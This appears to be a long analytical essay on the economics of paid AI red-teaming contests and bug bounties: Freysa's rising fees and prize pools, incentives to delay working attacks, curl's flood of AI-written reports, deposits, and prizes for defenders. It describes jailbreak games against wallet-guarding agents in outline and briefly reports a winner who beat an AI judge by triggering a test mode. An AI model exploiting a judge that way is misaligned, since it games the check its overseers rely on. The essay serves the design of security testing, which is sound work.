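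The nth message costs 10 × 1.0078^(n−1) dollars. Adding up the players' contributions gives a pool, just before that message, of

3,000 + 0.7 × 10 × [1.0078^(n−1) − 1] / 0.0078.

| Message | Fee | Pool before it | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $3,000 | 0.33% |
| 100 | $22 | $4,039 | 0.53% |
| 200 | $47 | $6,315 | 0.74% |
| 300 | $102 | $11,263 | 0.91% |
| 400 | $222 | $22,026 | 1.01% |
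| 482 | $420 | $39,779 | 1.06% |

Over the game, the pool grew about thirteenfold and the fee forty-twofold. Someone with a 0.8 per cent chance of success per message could expect to make money on each message until about the 230th and lose money after that, even though the prize was much larger by then. The 481 failed attempts also gave players a reason to stop. Those who stayed must have rated their own chances well above average, cared about something other than money, or misjudged the odds.

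The break-even probability rose because the pool started at $3,000. If the developers had started it at $897, which is the first fee multiplied by s/g, the probability would have been 1.11 per cent throughout. With a starting sum below $897, it would have begun higher and fallen towards 1.11 per cent. An organiser who wants the pool to attract more people as it grows has to slow or stop the fee's rise. For example, halving the rise to 0.39 per cent a message would halve the break-even probability's limit to 0.56 per cent.

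Freysa's $4,500 cap would have stopped the fee from rising, but only from the 788th message, when the pool would have held about $408,000. After that, each failure would have added $3,150 to the pool without raising the fee.

### Why the prize was larger than the formula gives

The reported figures don't quite fit these rules. The formula gives a final fee of $419.82, but The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports $449.22 and Willison reports $444.36. The prize is further off, since the pool should have held about $40,100 after 482 messages, some $7,200 less than the winner received.

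Players paid in ether, a cryptocurrency whose dollar price changes. Bitcoinist reports that the winner received 13.19 ether, so The Block's dollar figure for the prize implies a price of about $3,587 per ether. The game's software may have set the first fee at $10 worth of ether and then raised the amount of ether by 0.78 per cent each time. In that case, a 7 per cent rise in ether's price during the game, from about $3,350, would make the final fee match The Block's figure.

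The same rise would bring the pool to about $42,900, still $4,400 short. The rise in ether therefore explains the fee well but less than half of the gap in the prize. Either a starting pool of about $7,100 instead of $3,000 or a pool share of 78 per cent instead of 70 would account for the rest.

The discrepancy matters little for the economics. At the reported fee and prize, the winner needed a 0.95 per cent chance of success to break even, nearly three times the chance needed for the first message.

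### The organiser's share

For the players as a group, fees paid into the pool only move money from one player to another. The group gains the $3,000 starting sum and loses the 30 per cent of fees that stays out of the pool. If players pay F dollars in fees, their combined gain is

3,000 − 0.3F.

The players' combined result turns negative once fees pass $10,000, after about 280 messages. By the 482nd message, players had paid about $53,000 according to the formula, and had together lost nearly $12,900 after counting the winner's prize. The last 86 messages brought in half of the fees, so a small number of expensive late failures funded much of the prize.

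The developers may not have kept the full 30 per cent. They told The Block, in answers given in the agent's name, that half of it goes back to players and half pays for future games. Bitcoinist quotes a reading of the winning transaction that roughly agrees, in which 15 per cent of the fee buys players FAI, the game's own cryptocurrency token. If the tokens are valued at their purchase price, the players' combined loss falls to about $4,900, and the group starts losing money only after about 362 messages.

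The tokens' price changed after purchase, however. *Freysa AI Explained* (2026), published by Plisio, a cryptocurrency payment processor, reports that FAI's price was lowest the day after the game began, at $0.00001267, and highest about six weeks later, at $0.08. At those prices, the $1.50 of tokens that came with a $10 message could have grown to about $9,500. Nobody could have counted on this gain, and few people may have traded at the lowest price. But the price rise makes later Freysa games harder to interpret, because some players may have wanted the tokens more than the pot.

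The organiser's share also makes each attempt a worse bet. If all the fees went into the pool, the limit on the break-even probability would be 0.78 per cent instead of 1.11 per cent. If the organiser kept half, it would be 1.56 per cent.

Freysa's developers may have made a profit, before the cost of running the model. They put in $3,000 and, by the formula, took between $7,900 and $15,900 from the fees, depending on how the tokens are treated. In an ordinary bounty the sponsor pays for successful attacks, but here the attackers' fees paid for the test.

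A prize that grows with failed attempts is attractive to an organiser with a small budget, but it gives the organiser a reason to want attackers to fail. Each failed message brings in more money, and a break ends the income. The most profitable agent looks beatable but holds out for a long time. A company that wanted to find and fix the weakness would prefer the first message to succeed.

### What a low cap does

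The developers lowered the cap on message fees to $20 for the second game, Act II. They told The Block that the high cost of messages had scared many people off. The pool still received 70 per cent of each fee, so once the fee reached the cap, every failure added $14 to the prize without making the next attempt more expensive.

If Act II otherwise began like Act I, with a $3,000 pool and a $10 fee that rose 0.78 per cent with each message, the fee reached the cap at the 91st message.

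| Messages so far | Next fee | Pool | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $3,000 | 0.33% |
| 90 | $20 | $3,909 | 0.51% |
| 200 | $20 | $5,449 | 0.37% |
| 500 | $20 | $9,649 | 0.21% |
| 734 | $20 | $12,920 | 0.15% |

The last row is the prize the winner collected, $12,920. The number of messages is an estimate that depends on the starting sum, but the final break-even probability is not an estimate, because nobody paid more than $20. A player with one chance in 600 of winning could expect to profit at the end of Act II, while a player at the end of Act I needed better than one chance in 106. Under Act I's rules, the message after the 734th would have cost about $3,000.

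With a low cap, the prize therefore attracts weaker or less confident attackers the longer it goes unclaimed, as people usually expect of a growing pool. The cap also slows the prize's growth. The fixed increase of fourteen dollars is 0.36 per cent of the pool when the fee first reaches the cap and 0.11 per cent at the end. Like any fixed increase, it eventually becomes too small to offset the players' growing doubts.

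Act III capped the fee at $200 per message and sent 80 per cent of fees to the pool, and its winner took $20,843. Players had to get Freysa to declare love in a five-message conversation, and the developers revealed the agent's instructions gradually over seven days. One message at the $200 cap cost just under 1 per cent of the final prize, but if players paid for all five messages, a full attempt at that fee cost nearly 5 per cent. The cap alone therefore doesn't show how expensive a game is when an attack takes several paid steps.

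### Lottery rollovers

Lotteries have used growing prizes for much longer. When nobody wins a lotto jackpot, it rolls over to the next draw, and ticket sales usually rise. The ticket price stays the same, so a rollover resembles Act II more than Act I.

A larger jackpot can still be a worse bet if it attracts many more players. Suppose a lottery has $1 tickets, 14 million possible combinations and a $20 million jackpot that winners share. If other people buy 5 million tickets, one ticket's expected winnings are about $1.20. If they buy 20 million, the expected winnings fall to about 76 cents, because a winner will probably have to share. In a game like Freysa, the first winner takes the whole prize, so additional players lower each player's expected winnings by making it more likely that someone else wins first.

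But we can't learn from lotto whether growing pools attract good attackers. Every lotto ticket has the same chance of winning, and a run of draws without a winner has no bearing on the next draw. In red teaming, the chance of success depends on skill, and a run of failures is evidence about the next attempt's chances. Rollovers are good evidence that advertising a large jackpot sells tickets. An organiser that makes its money from attempt fees may be satisfied with that, but it will also draw attention from gambling regulators.

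### Waiting for a larger pool

A growing pool can also give people a reason to keep quiet about an attack that works. Suppose a player has a message that is certain to succeed. Sending it now earns the pool P, less the fee. If the player waits for somebody else's attempt, the pool grows by sf if that attempt fails, but there is a chance r that it succeeds and the player gets nothing. Ignoring the small rise in the player's own fee, waiting pays as long as

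r < sf/P.

The right-hand side is the rate at which the pool grows per message. Under Act I's rules, it rose from 0.23 per cent at the start to 0.74 per cent at the 482nd message, and would have approached 0.78 per cent with further messages. One message in 482 succeeded, a rate of 0.21 per cent. A player who expected rivals to succeed at that rate should have held back from the beginning.

The gain from waiting could be large. A player with the attack ready on the first day could have collected about $3,000 then. If each message from rivals had a 0.2 per cent chance of winning, there was a 38 per cent chance that the pool would still be unclaimed after 481 messages, when it would hold nearly $40,000. Waiting until then was therefore worth about $15,000 on average.

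Waiting also let a player learn from other people's attempts, which appeared in a shared chat. But it carried some risk even if nobody else won first. Starlog's *Freysa*, a review of the game's code, says that the model read earlier messages before answering a new one. An attack that worked in rehearsal could therefore fail after other players had changed the conversation.

If every player with a good idea waits for a larger prize, only players with bad ideas pay fees, and the pool stops growing when they leave.

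Players had less reason to wait in Act II. Rivals succeeded once in 482 messages, so a player with a working attack should have used it when the pool reached about $6,700. Beyond that point, the $14 that another message would add was not worth the risk of a rival winning first. The low cap on fees made attempts cheap and also encouraged people to use their best attack sooner.

In a game, the delay doesn't harm the organiser and may earn it fees. In a product that people are using, the delay leaves open a weakness the attacker already knows about, and a criminal may find it before the sponsor hears of it.

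### Paying the last sender

Freysa's developers also set rules for dividing the pot if nobody won. After 1,500 attempts, a timer would start, and the game would end if an hour passed without a message. According to Starlog, the last sender would get 10 per cent of the pool, and all participants would share the rest based on how many messages they had sent. Alea Research gives the last sender 20 per cent and the other players 90 per cent, which adds up to more than the whole pool, so Starlog's figure is more believable.

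Act I ended too early for this rule to matter, but the rule would have changed why players sent messages. With the fee at its $4,500 cap, the pool would have reached about $2.65 million after 1,500 messages, and the last player to send one would have received about $265,000. As an hour ran out, almost any player with $4,500 to spare would have had a reason to send another message, whatever it contained, and the other players would have had the same reason to respond with their own. The sponsor would have received many messages meant to restart the clock.

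The rule also favoured people who had sent cheap messages early, because each message earned an equal share, whatever it had cost. With the pool at $2.65 million, each message would have earned its sender about $1,590 from the shared part, which was 159 times the price of the first message but only about a third of the price of the last. A player who saw even a 1 per cent chance of the game lasting that long should have bought several messages at the start, without needing to put any thought into them.

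Players would have had to spend about $3.8 million on fees to get there. A low cap makes it much easier. With Act II's $20 fee and the same starting sum, 1,500 messages would cost players about $29,500 and produce a pool of about $23,600. If the same fallback applied, the player who sent the last message could win $2,360 for a $20 fee.

Fomo3D, an earlier cryptocurrency game, attracted players mainly with a prize for the last buyer. If nobody bought a token for 24 hours, the last person to have bought one took 48 per cent of the prize pool, according to *Security Analysis of Ponzi Schemes in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2025). The game once held nearly 30,000 ether, so a last-payer prize can bring in money. But Fomo3D's players only had to buy tokens, and a red-teaming contest that pays the last sender likewise rewards people for buying attempts.

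Organisers could better use an unclaimed pool by carrying it into the next game or refunding it in proportion to the fees each player paid. Neither option rewards players for when they send a message, though a refund weakens the fee's effect during the game because players know they may get their money back.

### Rewards for reporting early

A sponsor that wants to hear about a weakness quickly should offer a bounty that makes waiting expensive. *CrudiTEE* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) designs such a bounty for cryptocurrency wallets. The secret key that controls a wallet is split between several secure computers, and a thief has to steal enough of the parts to take the money. The wallet's operator wants the thief to stop after the first part and report the weakness, so that the operator can replace the key.

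Zhou and colleagues explain the problem with the example of a key that has three parts. Each part costs a thief $0.80 to steal and sells for $1, so a thief who steals and sells all three makes a profit of $0.60.

| Bounty | What the thief does | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| $1.01 for each part | Steals all three, then reports | $3.03 |
| $3.01 for any number of parts | Reports after the first | $3.01 |
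| $1.41 for any number of parts | Reports after the first | $1.41 |

A bounty that grows with the number of parts pays the thief to continue. With the flat $1.41 bounty, the thief makes a profit of $0.61 after one part, a cent more than from stealing and selling all three, and has no reason to go further. This example assumes that the operator knows the thief's costs. For the realistic case, in which the operator doesn't, Zhou and colleagues model an attacker who decides after each step whether to stop, then choose the rewards that work best across a range of costs and success rates.

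They also account for when a report is submitted, so that an attacker does best by reporting at once. Earlier work on bounties relied on competition to bring in early reports, since a finder who delays may lose to somebody else. Zhou and colleagues object that a malicious attacker may be the only person who knows about the weakness. In the Freysa arithmetic, r is then close to zero, so any growth in the prize makes waiting worthwhile.

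Their evidence comes from a model, and partial success is easier to reward in their setting than in an AI contest. A stolen part of a key proves partial success, so the operator can pay for it. An attacker halfway to a jailbreak often has nothing comparable to submit. A sponsor could define intermediate results itself, as OpenAI does when it considers smaller awards for partial wins on its biology bounty, but the awards would need to be large enough that people don't hold back partial results while they try for the full prize.

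If nobody has broken a system after several months, attracting a capable attacker will probably take more money, but a reward that falls with time offers less. A hard target needs a rising prize, but attackers have more reason to report breaks promptly if the prize does not rise, or at least does not rise predictably.

One compromise is to raise the prize in occasional steps, without announcing them in advance, and to pay recent finders the difference. OpenAI paid recent finders the difference when it raised its security bounties in November 2026. This compromise suits a standing programme that pays for many findings, but it can't help in a game with a single pot, because the first break ends the game and the prize never rises afterwards.

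### Pots that the sponsor tops up

The sponsor can also fund the prize's growth. Constellation Gate, which sells software that screens messages to AI agents, runs a challenge in which an agent guards the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. According to the company's *Break the Gate*, entry is free, the company adds to the wallet every day without an upper limit, and the first person to extract the key takes everything. The next round starts with a new key and an empty wallet.

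Attackers here risk only their time, and the chance of success they need to break even falls every day as the prize grows. They can't lose money as a group, so this contest avoids the main objection to Freysa's design. The organiser earns no money from failed attempts, but it gets advertising and, by its own account, labelled examples that improve its product.

The incentive to wait is stronger, though, because the pot grows even when nobody plays. Suppose the sponsor adds $100 a day and rivals have a 1 per cent chance of winning on any given day. After t days the pot holds $100t, so waiting one more day increases it by a fraction 1/t. An attacker with a working attack should wait until that growth falls to 1 per cent, the daily risk of losing the pot to a rival, which takes 100 days. By then there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody else has won, but waiting still wins about $3,700 on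 average, compared with $100 for winning on the first day.

Meanwhile, the sponsor would be advertising a defence that had held for months, even though somebody knew how to break it. This is one reason to be careful about treating a rising reward as a measure of security. The reset after each win also encourages people to hold back attacks, because anyone with a second working attack has little reason to use it when the wallet is almost empty.

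Constellation Gate says its defence learns from every attempt. If so, an attack may stop working while its owner waits for the pot to grow, and attackers who believe this will attack sooner. Regular updates to the tested system could partly offset the incentive to wait, if they are frequent enough to worry someone who already has a working attack.

Fixed prizes avoid the problem. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest in which attackers tried to make an AI payment agent send money to recipients its policy did not allow. The organisers offered fixed prizes of $500, $1,000 and $5,000 for the three hardest levels. The contest ran from March to August 2026, but 97.7 per cent of the attacks arrived between 6 and 12 March, and nobody won the $5,000.

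This fits the idea that people act early when they gain nothing by waiting, but the evidence is weak because ordinary bug bounties also get most of their attention soon after they open. A fair test would give two groups the same challenge at the same time, one with a fixed prize and the other with a growing prize, and record when each attacker first had a working attack.

### King Arthur and the later games

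By 2026, games of this kind were attracting far more people. Stormrae, a company that collects data from people attacking AI systems, ran a challenge called King Arthur in which participants tried to persuade an AI agent to hand over its cryptocurrency. Players bought credits, and 70 per cent of what they spent went into the prize pool. In a press release syndicated as The Defiant's *Stormrae Hosts Record Breaking Solana-Based AI Challenge With 15,000 Participants* (2026), the company claims that 14,959 participants sent 64,526 prompts and achieved five breaks, and that the winners were paid more than $28,000.

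| | Freysa, Act I | King Arthur (company's claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 195 | 14,959 |
| Messages | 482 | 64,526 |
| Messages per participant | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Breaks | 1 | 5 |
| Total paid to winners | $47,316 | Over $28,000 |
| Payout per message | $98 | $0.43 |
| Payout per break | $47,316 | About $5,600 |

King Arthur looks like a very cheap source of attack data at 43 cents a prompt, and it may have cost Stormrae even less. If players' purchases funded all of the prizes, players spent about $40,000, and Stormrae kept about $12,000 of it.

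The press release presents the event's size as a benchmark for public red teaming and reports that it drew more than 130 times as many prompts as Freysa. That number mostly reflects how cheap the prompts were. Freysa's later players paid hundreds of dollars per message, so they had good reason to prepare each one carefully. In King Arthur, about one prompt in 12,900 succeeded, which could mean the agent was harder to break, people put less work into each prompt, or both. Stormrae did not say whether the five breaks exploited different weaknesses.

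Stormrae announced a second challenge, Merlin, and said that more than 180,000 people had joined the waiting list.

Freysa's developers went on to smaller games and then a much larger one. Alea Research lists prizes of $15,632 for the Meme Engine, where players submitted guides to making memes, and $6,842 for Encyclopedia Galactica, which asked for entries to a store of knowledge. Neither game asked players to break a safeguard. But according to Alea Research, the Meme Engine's growing prize, meant for the best entry, went to a player who attacked the judge by triggering a test mode.

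Act IV, in February 2025, moved further from red teaming because it had no stated rule to break. Players created AI "twins" to represent them, and the twins competed for influence on a private social network for 18 days. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* reported more than 1,200 twins and a pool of over $200,000. Players filled the pool by paying an entry price, which Plisio puts at 0.09 ether per twin. The pool was more than four times the size of Act I's.

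## What does charging for each attempt do?

Freysa charged for every message and put most of the money in the prize pool. A fee can also pay for running and judging the attempts, discourage careless ones and slow automated attacks. The sponsor could cover the prize and the running and judging costs instead, and a limit on the number of attempts may be enough to discourage carelessness and slow automation.

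### Fees and daily limits

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers look for pictures that make a program mistake a bird for a bicycle, or the reverse. At least three people have to check each picture, so the proposal limits each team to ten attacks a day. It charges no fee. If 20 teams entered, the organisers would judge at most 200 pictures a day. A fee could cover the cost of judging, but without a limit the organisers still wouldn't know how many judges to hire. The limit also discourages careless attempts, since a team that can submit only ten pictures a day will choose its best ones.

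The limit does little to slow the search for attacks in this contest, because attackers receive the program and can test as many pictures as they like on their own computers. If they could reach the system only through a public interface, the same limit would restrict the search too.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a fee of f per attempt adds f/p to the average cost of a break. The fee therefore adds most to the costs of people who make many attempts that are unlikely to succeed. The figures below are made up.

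| | Careful person | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 1% | 0.01% |
| Cost per attempt | $10 | $0.01 |
| Average cost of a break, no fee | $1,000 | $100 |
| Average cost of a break, $1 fee | $1,100 | $10,100 |
| Average time to a break at ten attempts a day | 10 days | 1,000 days |

Either measure would stop this automated attacker, but the limit works only if the organiser can tell attackers apart. Someone with a hundred accounts could make a thousand attempts a day. Brown and colleagues would admit teams with an e-mail address linked to a published research paper, and let everyone else apply to a review board. The best reason to charge a fee is that it needs no such check, because a thousand attempts cost a thousand fees however many accounts they come from.

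Fees are much weaker against a capable automated attacker. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI ran an automated system on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The system found 2,300 possible flaws and produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Each exploit cost about $1,279 in computing. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has historically paid $20,000 for one. A winning entrant with such a system could pay a $1,000 entry fee and still make more than $17,000. The fee would mainly give entrants a reason to check that an exploit works before submitting it.

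Sponsors may not want to keep such attackers out, since their findings are real and criminals will have similar tools. If criminals face neither a fee nor a limit, a test that imposes either will make the system look harder to break than it is.

### The flood of reports to curl

The case for charging is strongest when an attempt takes almost no effort to make but a lot to judge. Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, faced this problem. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had run a bug bounty since 2019. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities, about $1,100 each. But people had begun to send in reports written by chatbots, many of which described flaws that did not exist.

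According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), only about 5 per cent of the reports curl received in the first half of 2025 were genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the security team each spent half an hour to three hours on every report, though some had only about three hours a week for curl. The team therefore spent 1.5 to 12 hours on each report, or 30 to 240 hours for each genuine vulnerability. At $50 an hour, reading reports took at least $1,500 of the team's time for every $1,100 curl paid in rewards.

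Stenberg tried several ways to discourage bad reports without charging for them. According to the Linux news site LWN, he asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some extent, but ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) reported that one of the people he ridiculed said it had ruined their professional life.

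In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. Stenberg ended the bounty, effective 1 February, to remove what he called "the incentive for people to submit crap".

He had also considered charging reporters a fee that they would get back if their report was valid. He expected it to slow them down significantly, but thought it "a rather hostile way" for an open-source project to behave. Neither curl nor HackerOne, the platform it used, had a system for collecting the money, and he did not want the trouble of managing it. Removing the reward was simpler, but it took money away from good reporters as well as bad ones.

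### How a deposit changes the decision to report

A refundable fee is a deposit. Let v be the chance that a report is valid, R the reward, d the deposit and c the cost of writing the report. For someone who cares only about money, filing is worthwhile if

v × R − (1 − v) × d > c.

A report therefore breaks even when its chance of being valid is (c + d)/(R + d). With a non-refundable fee f, the break-even chance is (c + f)/R. The table assumes a $1,000 reward and a report that costs $1 to write, as it might with a chatbot's help. The last two columns give the average charge to a reporter whose reports are valid 80 per cent of the time.

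| Amount | Break-even chance, deposit | Break-even chance, fee | Good reporter's average charge, deposit | Good reporter's average charge, fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | 4.9% | 5.1% | $10 | $50 |
| $250 | 20.1% | 25.1% | $50 | $250 |

Without a deposit, sending a report is profitable even if it has only a one in a thousand chance of being right. With a $50 deposit, the chance must be nearly one in twenty. A $50 fee would have about the same effect but would cost the good reporter five times as much. A deposit is therefore the better way to discourage bad reports, and a fee's only advantage is that it raises more money.

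At curl's 2025 rate of 5 per cent and the table's reward, a $50 deposit would have cut the expected profit on an average report from $49 to $1.50. That average combines people who had confirmed a flaw with people who had pasted in a chatbot's answer, and the second group would have expected to lose money.

But a deposit discourages people only if they know their chances are poor. Stenberg thought many of the senders sincerely believed they were helping. Someone who wrongly thinks they have a 50 per cent chance of being right still expects to make $474 after allowing for the deposit. Losing $50 might correct the mistake, which a ban did not do, but the security team would first have to read at least one bad report from each of these people.

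A deposit gives a sponsor that judges reports another reason to reject them. If it rejects a valid report, it keeps the deposit as well as the reward, so forfeited deposits should go to somebody else. Readers commenting on Hackaday's *The CURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) suggested giving them to charity or using them to increase the rewards for verified bugs. Increasing the rewards would compensate good reporters for having to put money down.

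### What happened after curl stopped paying

At first, dropping the reward seemed to work. In late February, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and he acknowledged that people might not have found the new address yet. In March, curl went back to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

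The reports returned, and they were much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) explained in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, but invented flaws were no longer a problem. The share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15 or 16 per cent. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, 2026). For several days in October it received about ten a day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week* newsletter, 24 October 2026).

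Ending the bounty therefore didn't keep people away for long, and it probably wasn't what improved the reports. Stenberg credits better tools, according to *New problem*, an article in the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen. In the same article, the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used free programs, describe the same change. Curl never tried a deposit, so we can't tell from its history how well one would have worked in 2025.

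A deposit would be the wrong remedy for curl now. Even if curl still paid $1,000, a $50 deposit wouldn't deter someone whose report had a 15 per cent chance of being valid, because the break-even chance is only 4.9 per cent. Deterring them would take a deposit of about $175, which would keep out only five or six invalid reports for each real vulnerability it kept out. A deposit also makes no sense without a reward (R = 0), because volunteers would gain no money from a valid report and would lose their deposit if curl judged the report invalid.

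Many reports are also hard to class as valid or invalid. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43 per cent of curl's reports earlier in 2026 described a real bug that was not a vulnerability. If curl refunded only people who reported vulnerabilities, it would keep about 85 per cent of deposits, many of them from people who had found something worth fixing. Refunding the deposit for any real bug would be fairer and reduce that share to about 42 per cent, but it would not deter people from reporting minor bugs as security emergencies.

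### Rationing the reviewers' time

The curl project was receiving good reports faster than it could read them, so it accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Stenberg announced the break two weeks beforehand in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The pause exempted senders with a paid support contract, according to the Czech site Root.cz's *Projekt curl nebude v létě přijímat hlášení o chybách, vývojáři chtějí klid* (2026). These contracts are meant for companies, and they were the only way to pay for the team's attention during the break.

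Since late October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. More than 90 per cent of the reports in recent years fell below high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but hopes outsiders will do some of it. The disadvantage is that criminals can read about these flaws before curl has fixed them. By mid-November, more than 50 reports had arrived this way (Stenberg, *Daniel's week* newsletter, 14 November 2026).

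curl also limits each contributor to two open pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. This is a better kind of limit than a daily one for many purposes. Contributors whose changes are good and quick to check can make dozens in a month, while those who send in two confusing ones have to sort them out before they can send a third. A red-teaming contest could copy this by letting each attacker have, say, three attempts awaiting judgement. The queue could then never exceed three times the number of attackers, though this too requires the organiser to stop people from opening extra accounts.

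### Who loses when attempts cost money

Even a refundable charge burdens skilled people who have little money. The median report in Sridhar and Ng's data took 52 days to resolve. At that rate, someone who files one report a week with a $50 deposit on each would have about $370 tied up at any time. This matters to the many bug hunters who are students, and to those in countries where $370 is a month's wages.

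A deposit quickly loses its effect as it gets smaller. A $5 deposit against a $1,000 reward raises the break-even chance only to 0.6 per cent. A Hackaday reader argued that, for curl, a nominal fee would be too small to keep out bad reports, while a larger one would turn away people who find a bug by accident.

Attempt fees also charge attackers for the failures they learn from. Suppose an attacker needs 20 messages to understand how a chatbot responds, and only then has a 5 per cent chance of success with each message. At $10 a message, the attacker must pay $200 before having any chance of winning. Some will give up, and others will practise on another system, where the sponsor can't see what they try. A deposit on a bug report does less harm, because the reporter has usually finished exploring before filing. An organiser could offer a free practice copy of the system and charge only for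 attempts that count towards the prize.

When a judge wrongly rejects a valid report, the reporter loses both the reward and the deposit. With a $1,000 reward and a $50 deposit, rejection leaves the reporter $1,050 worse off than acceptance. If judges wrongly reject one valid report in ten, a reporter who is always right earns an average of $894 per report, compared with $899 without a deposit. The deposit accounts for little of the loss, but people who tolerate unpaid work may well refuse to pay for somebody else's mistake, and they are the people a sponsor most needs to keep.

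The obvious answer is to let attackers appeal and to refund those who win. In Brown and colleagues' proposal, defenders can appeal against a judgement, but attackers can do so only in exceptional cases, because it is usually easier for them to upload a similar picture and try again. That reasoning depends on uploads being free. Once attempts cost money, attackers need the same right to appeal, preferably to someone who has no claim on the forfeited deposits. Publishing rejected reports, as curl tries to do, would also help outsiders see whether the judges are fair. People who submit duplicates deserve a refund too, because when many people use the same tools, several may report the same flaw within days, and the later ones have done nothing wrong.

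Free first attempts would help newcomers, but also anyone willing to open a new account for every attempt. Another Hackaday reader proposed the opposite, charging for an account's first reports and waiving the fee once the account has a valid one. This would make new accounts expensive without charging established researchers, but newcomers would bear the full cost.

One way around this is to let newcomers either pay a deposit or show who they are. Brown and colleagues' review board could check newcomers who choose the second option, since a student without a published paper could apply to it and enter free. Stenberg has asked for platforms to let projects set a minimum account age, which would make people who open new accounts wait instead of pay. But people can open accounts early and leave them unused, so this works best against those who did not plan ahead.

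### When a smaller field works harder

Economists have mostly studied fees that contestants pay once to enter, rather than fees for each attempt. In a 1995 model of research tournaments, Curtis Taylor showed that free entry is not the best policy for a sponsor, because each researcher does less work when there are more rivals. In 1999 Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee found that the best number of entrants is two in a large class of such contests.

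A standard model explains the advantage. In it, each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, and somebody always wins. If N equally able contestants compete for a prize V, each puts in effort worth (N − 1)V/N². Suppose each must also spend $100 worth of time learning about the system before starting.

| | Ten entrants | Two entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | $10,000 | $18,000 |
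| Effort per entrant | $900 | $4,500 |
| Total effort | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Highest entry fee each would pay | $0 | $4,400 |
| Sponsor's cost after fees | $10,000 | $9,200 |

The two entrants each work five times as hard, and the sponsor gets the same total effort for $800 less. The $800 is the value of the time that eight other people would have spent learning about the system. Without the fee, however, the smaller contest would cost the sponsor $18,000. If the sponsor cut the field to two and left the prize at $10,000, total effort would fall from $9,000 to $5,000.

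This could suit a sponsor that wants one very difficult attack on a system that takes weeks to understand. It is much less suitable for a sponsor that wants a long list of weaknesses, because in the model an hour of work counts the same whoever does it. Maillart and colleagues found instead that each bug hunter runs out of discoveries, so ten people should find more than two who work five times as long.

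A $4,400 fee would also select for wealth and confidence as much as for skill. Similarly, Fullerton and McAfee showed that ordinary auctions for places in a contest do not reliably pick the most able contestants, and they designed another kind of auction that does. AI companies can more simply look at people's past work and invite the best, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for some of their bounties.

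An attempt fee makes each further attempt more expensive, whereas an entry fee, once paid, gives contestants no reason to make fewer attempts. Suppose the ten entrants spend $10 worth of time on each attempt. Without a fee, their $9,000 of effort amounts to 900 attempts. If the organiser charges $10 an attempt and keeps the money, they still spend $9,000 in total, but half goes on fees and they make only 450 attempts.

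If the organiser adds all the fees to the prize, the number of attempts returns to 900. Each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to the number of attempts they make, so on average they win back what they pay in fees. If the organiser adds 70 per cent of the fees, as Freysa's did, contestants make about 690 attempts. Among equally able contestants, only the part of the fee that stays out of the prize discourages attempts. A fee that goes entirely into the prize can still discourage people who know they are less able than the rest, because on average they would win back less than they paid in fees.

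## How should the defender be paid?

Fees and prizes affect how hard people attack a system, and paying defenders can also affect how well they build it. A company testing its own product already has reasons to make it secure, but a contest that invites outsiders to build defences has to offer them an incentive.

### Half the pool for 90 days unbroken

The 2018 bird-or-bicycle proposal by Brown and colleagues would have split the prize pool equally between attackers and defenders. The first defence to survive 90 days would win the defenders' half. Attackers would get a small prize for breaking a previously unbroken defence, and teams that broke it in the same week would share that prize.

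The 90 days began when somebody "staked" the defence, which meant putting up the money for the attackers' prize. Every few weeks, a review board would choose the most promising entries and stake them with the organisers' money. The organisers didn't expect to afford to stake every entry, so a team could also stake its own defence. The team would lose the money to whoever broke the defence, but get it back along with the defenders' prize if nobody did.

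Staking your own defence works much like paying a deposit on a bug report. Let K be the stake, D the defenders' prize and q the chance that the defence wins. If we ignore the possibility that it survives but another defence gets there first, staking is worthwhile when

qD > (1 − q)K,

or q > K/(K + D). Brown and colleagues left the amounts open. With a $1,000 stake and a $50,000 prize, a team needs only about a 2 per cent chance of winning. The stake would therefore keep out people with hopeless entries, but hardly anyone with a serious idea.

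A prize for lasting 90 days rewards strong defences much more than weak ones. The table compares two defences, each with a constant daily chance of being broken.

| Daily chance of a break | Chance of lasting 90 days | Average days survived, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 59 |
| 5% | 1% | 19 |

The stronger defence is about 41 times as likely as the weaker one to win the prize, but it would earn only about three times as much from a daily income. The single prize suits a sponsor that wants one exceptional defence. If the sponsor wants many decent ones to study, a daily income will attract more teams, because most would expect to win nothing under the 90-day rule.

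The rule also gives defenders a reason to attack one another. Only the first defence to last long enough wins, so a team whose defence has lasted 30 days gains by breaking one that has lasted 80. These teams know the problem well and may be among the best attackers.

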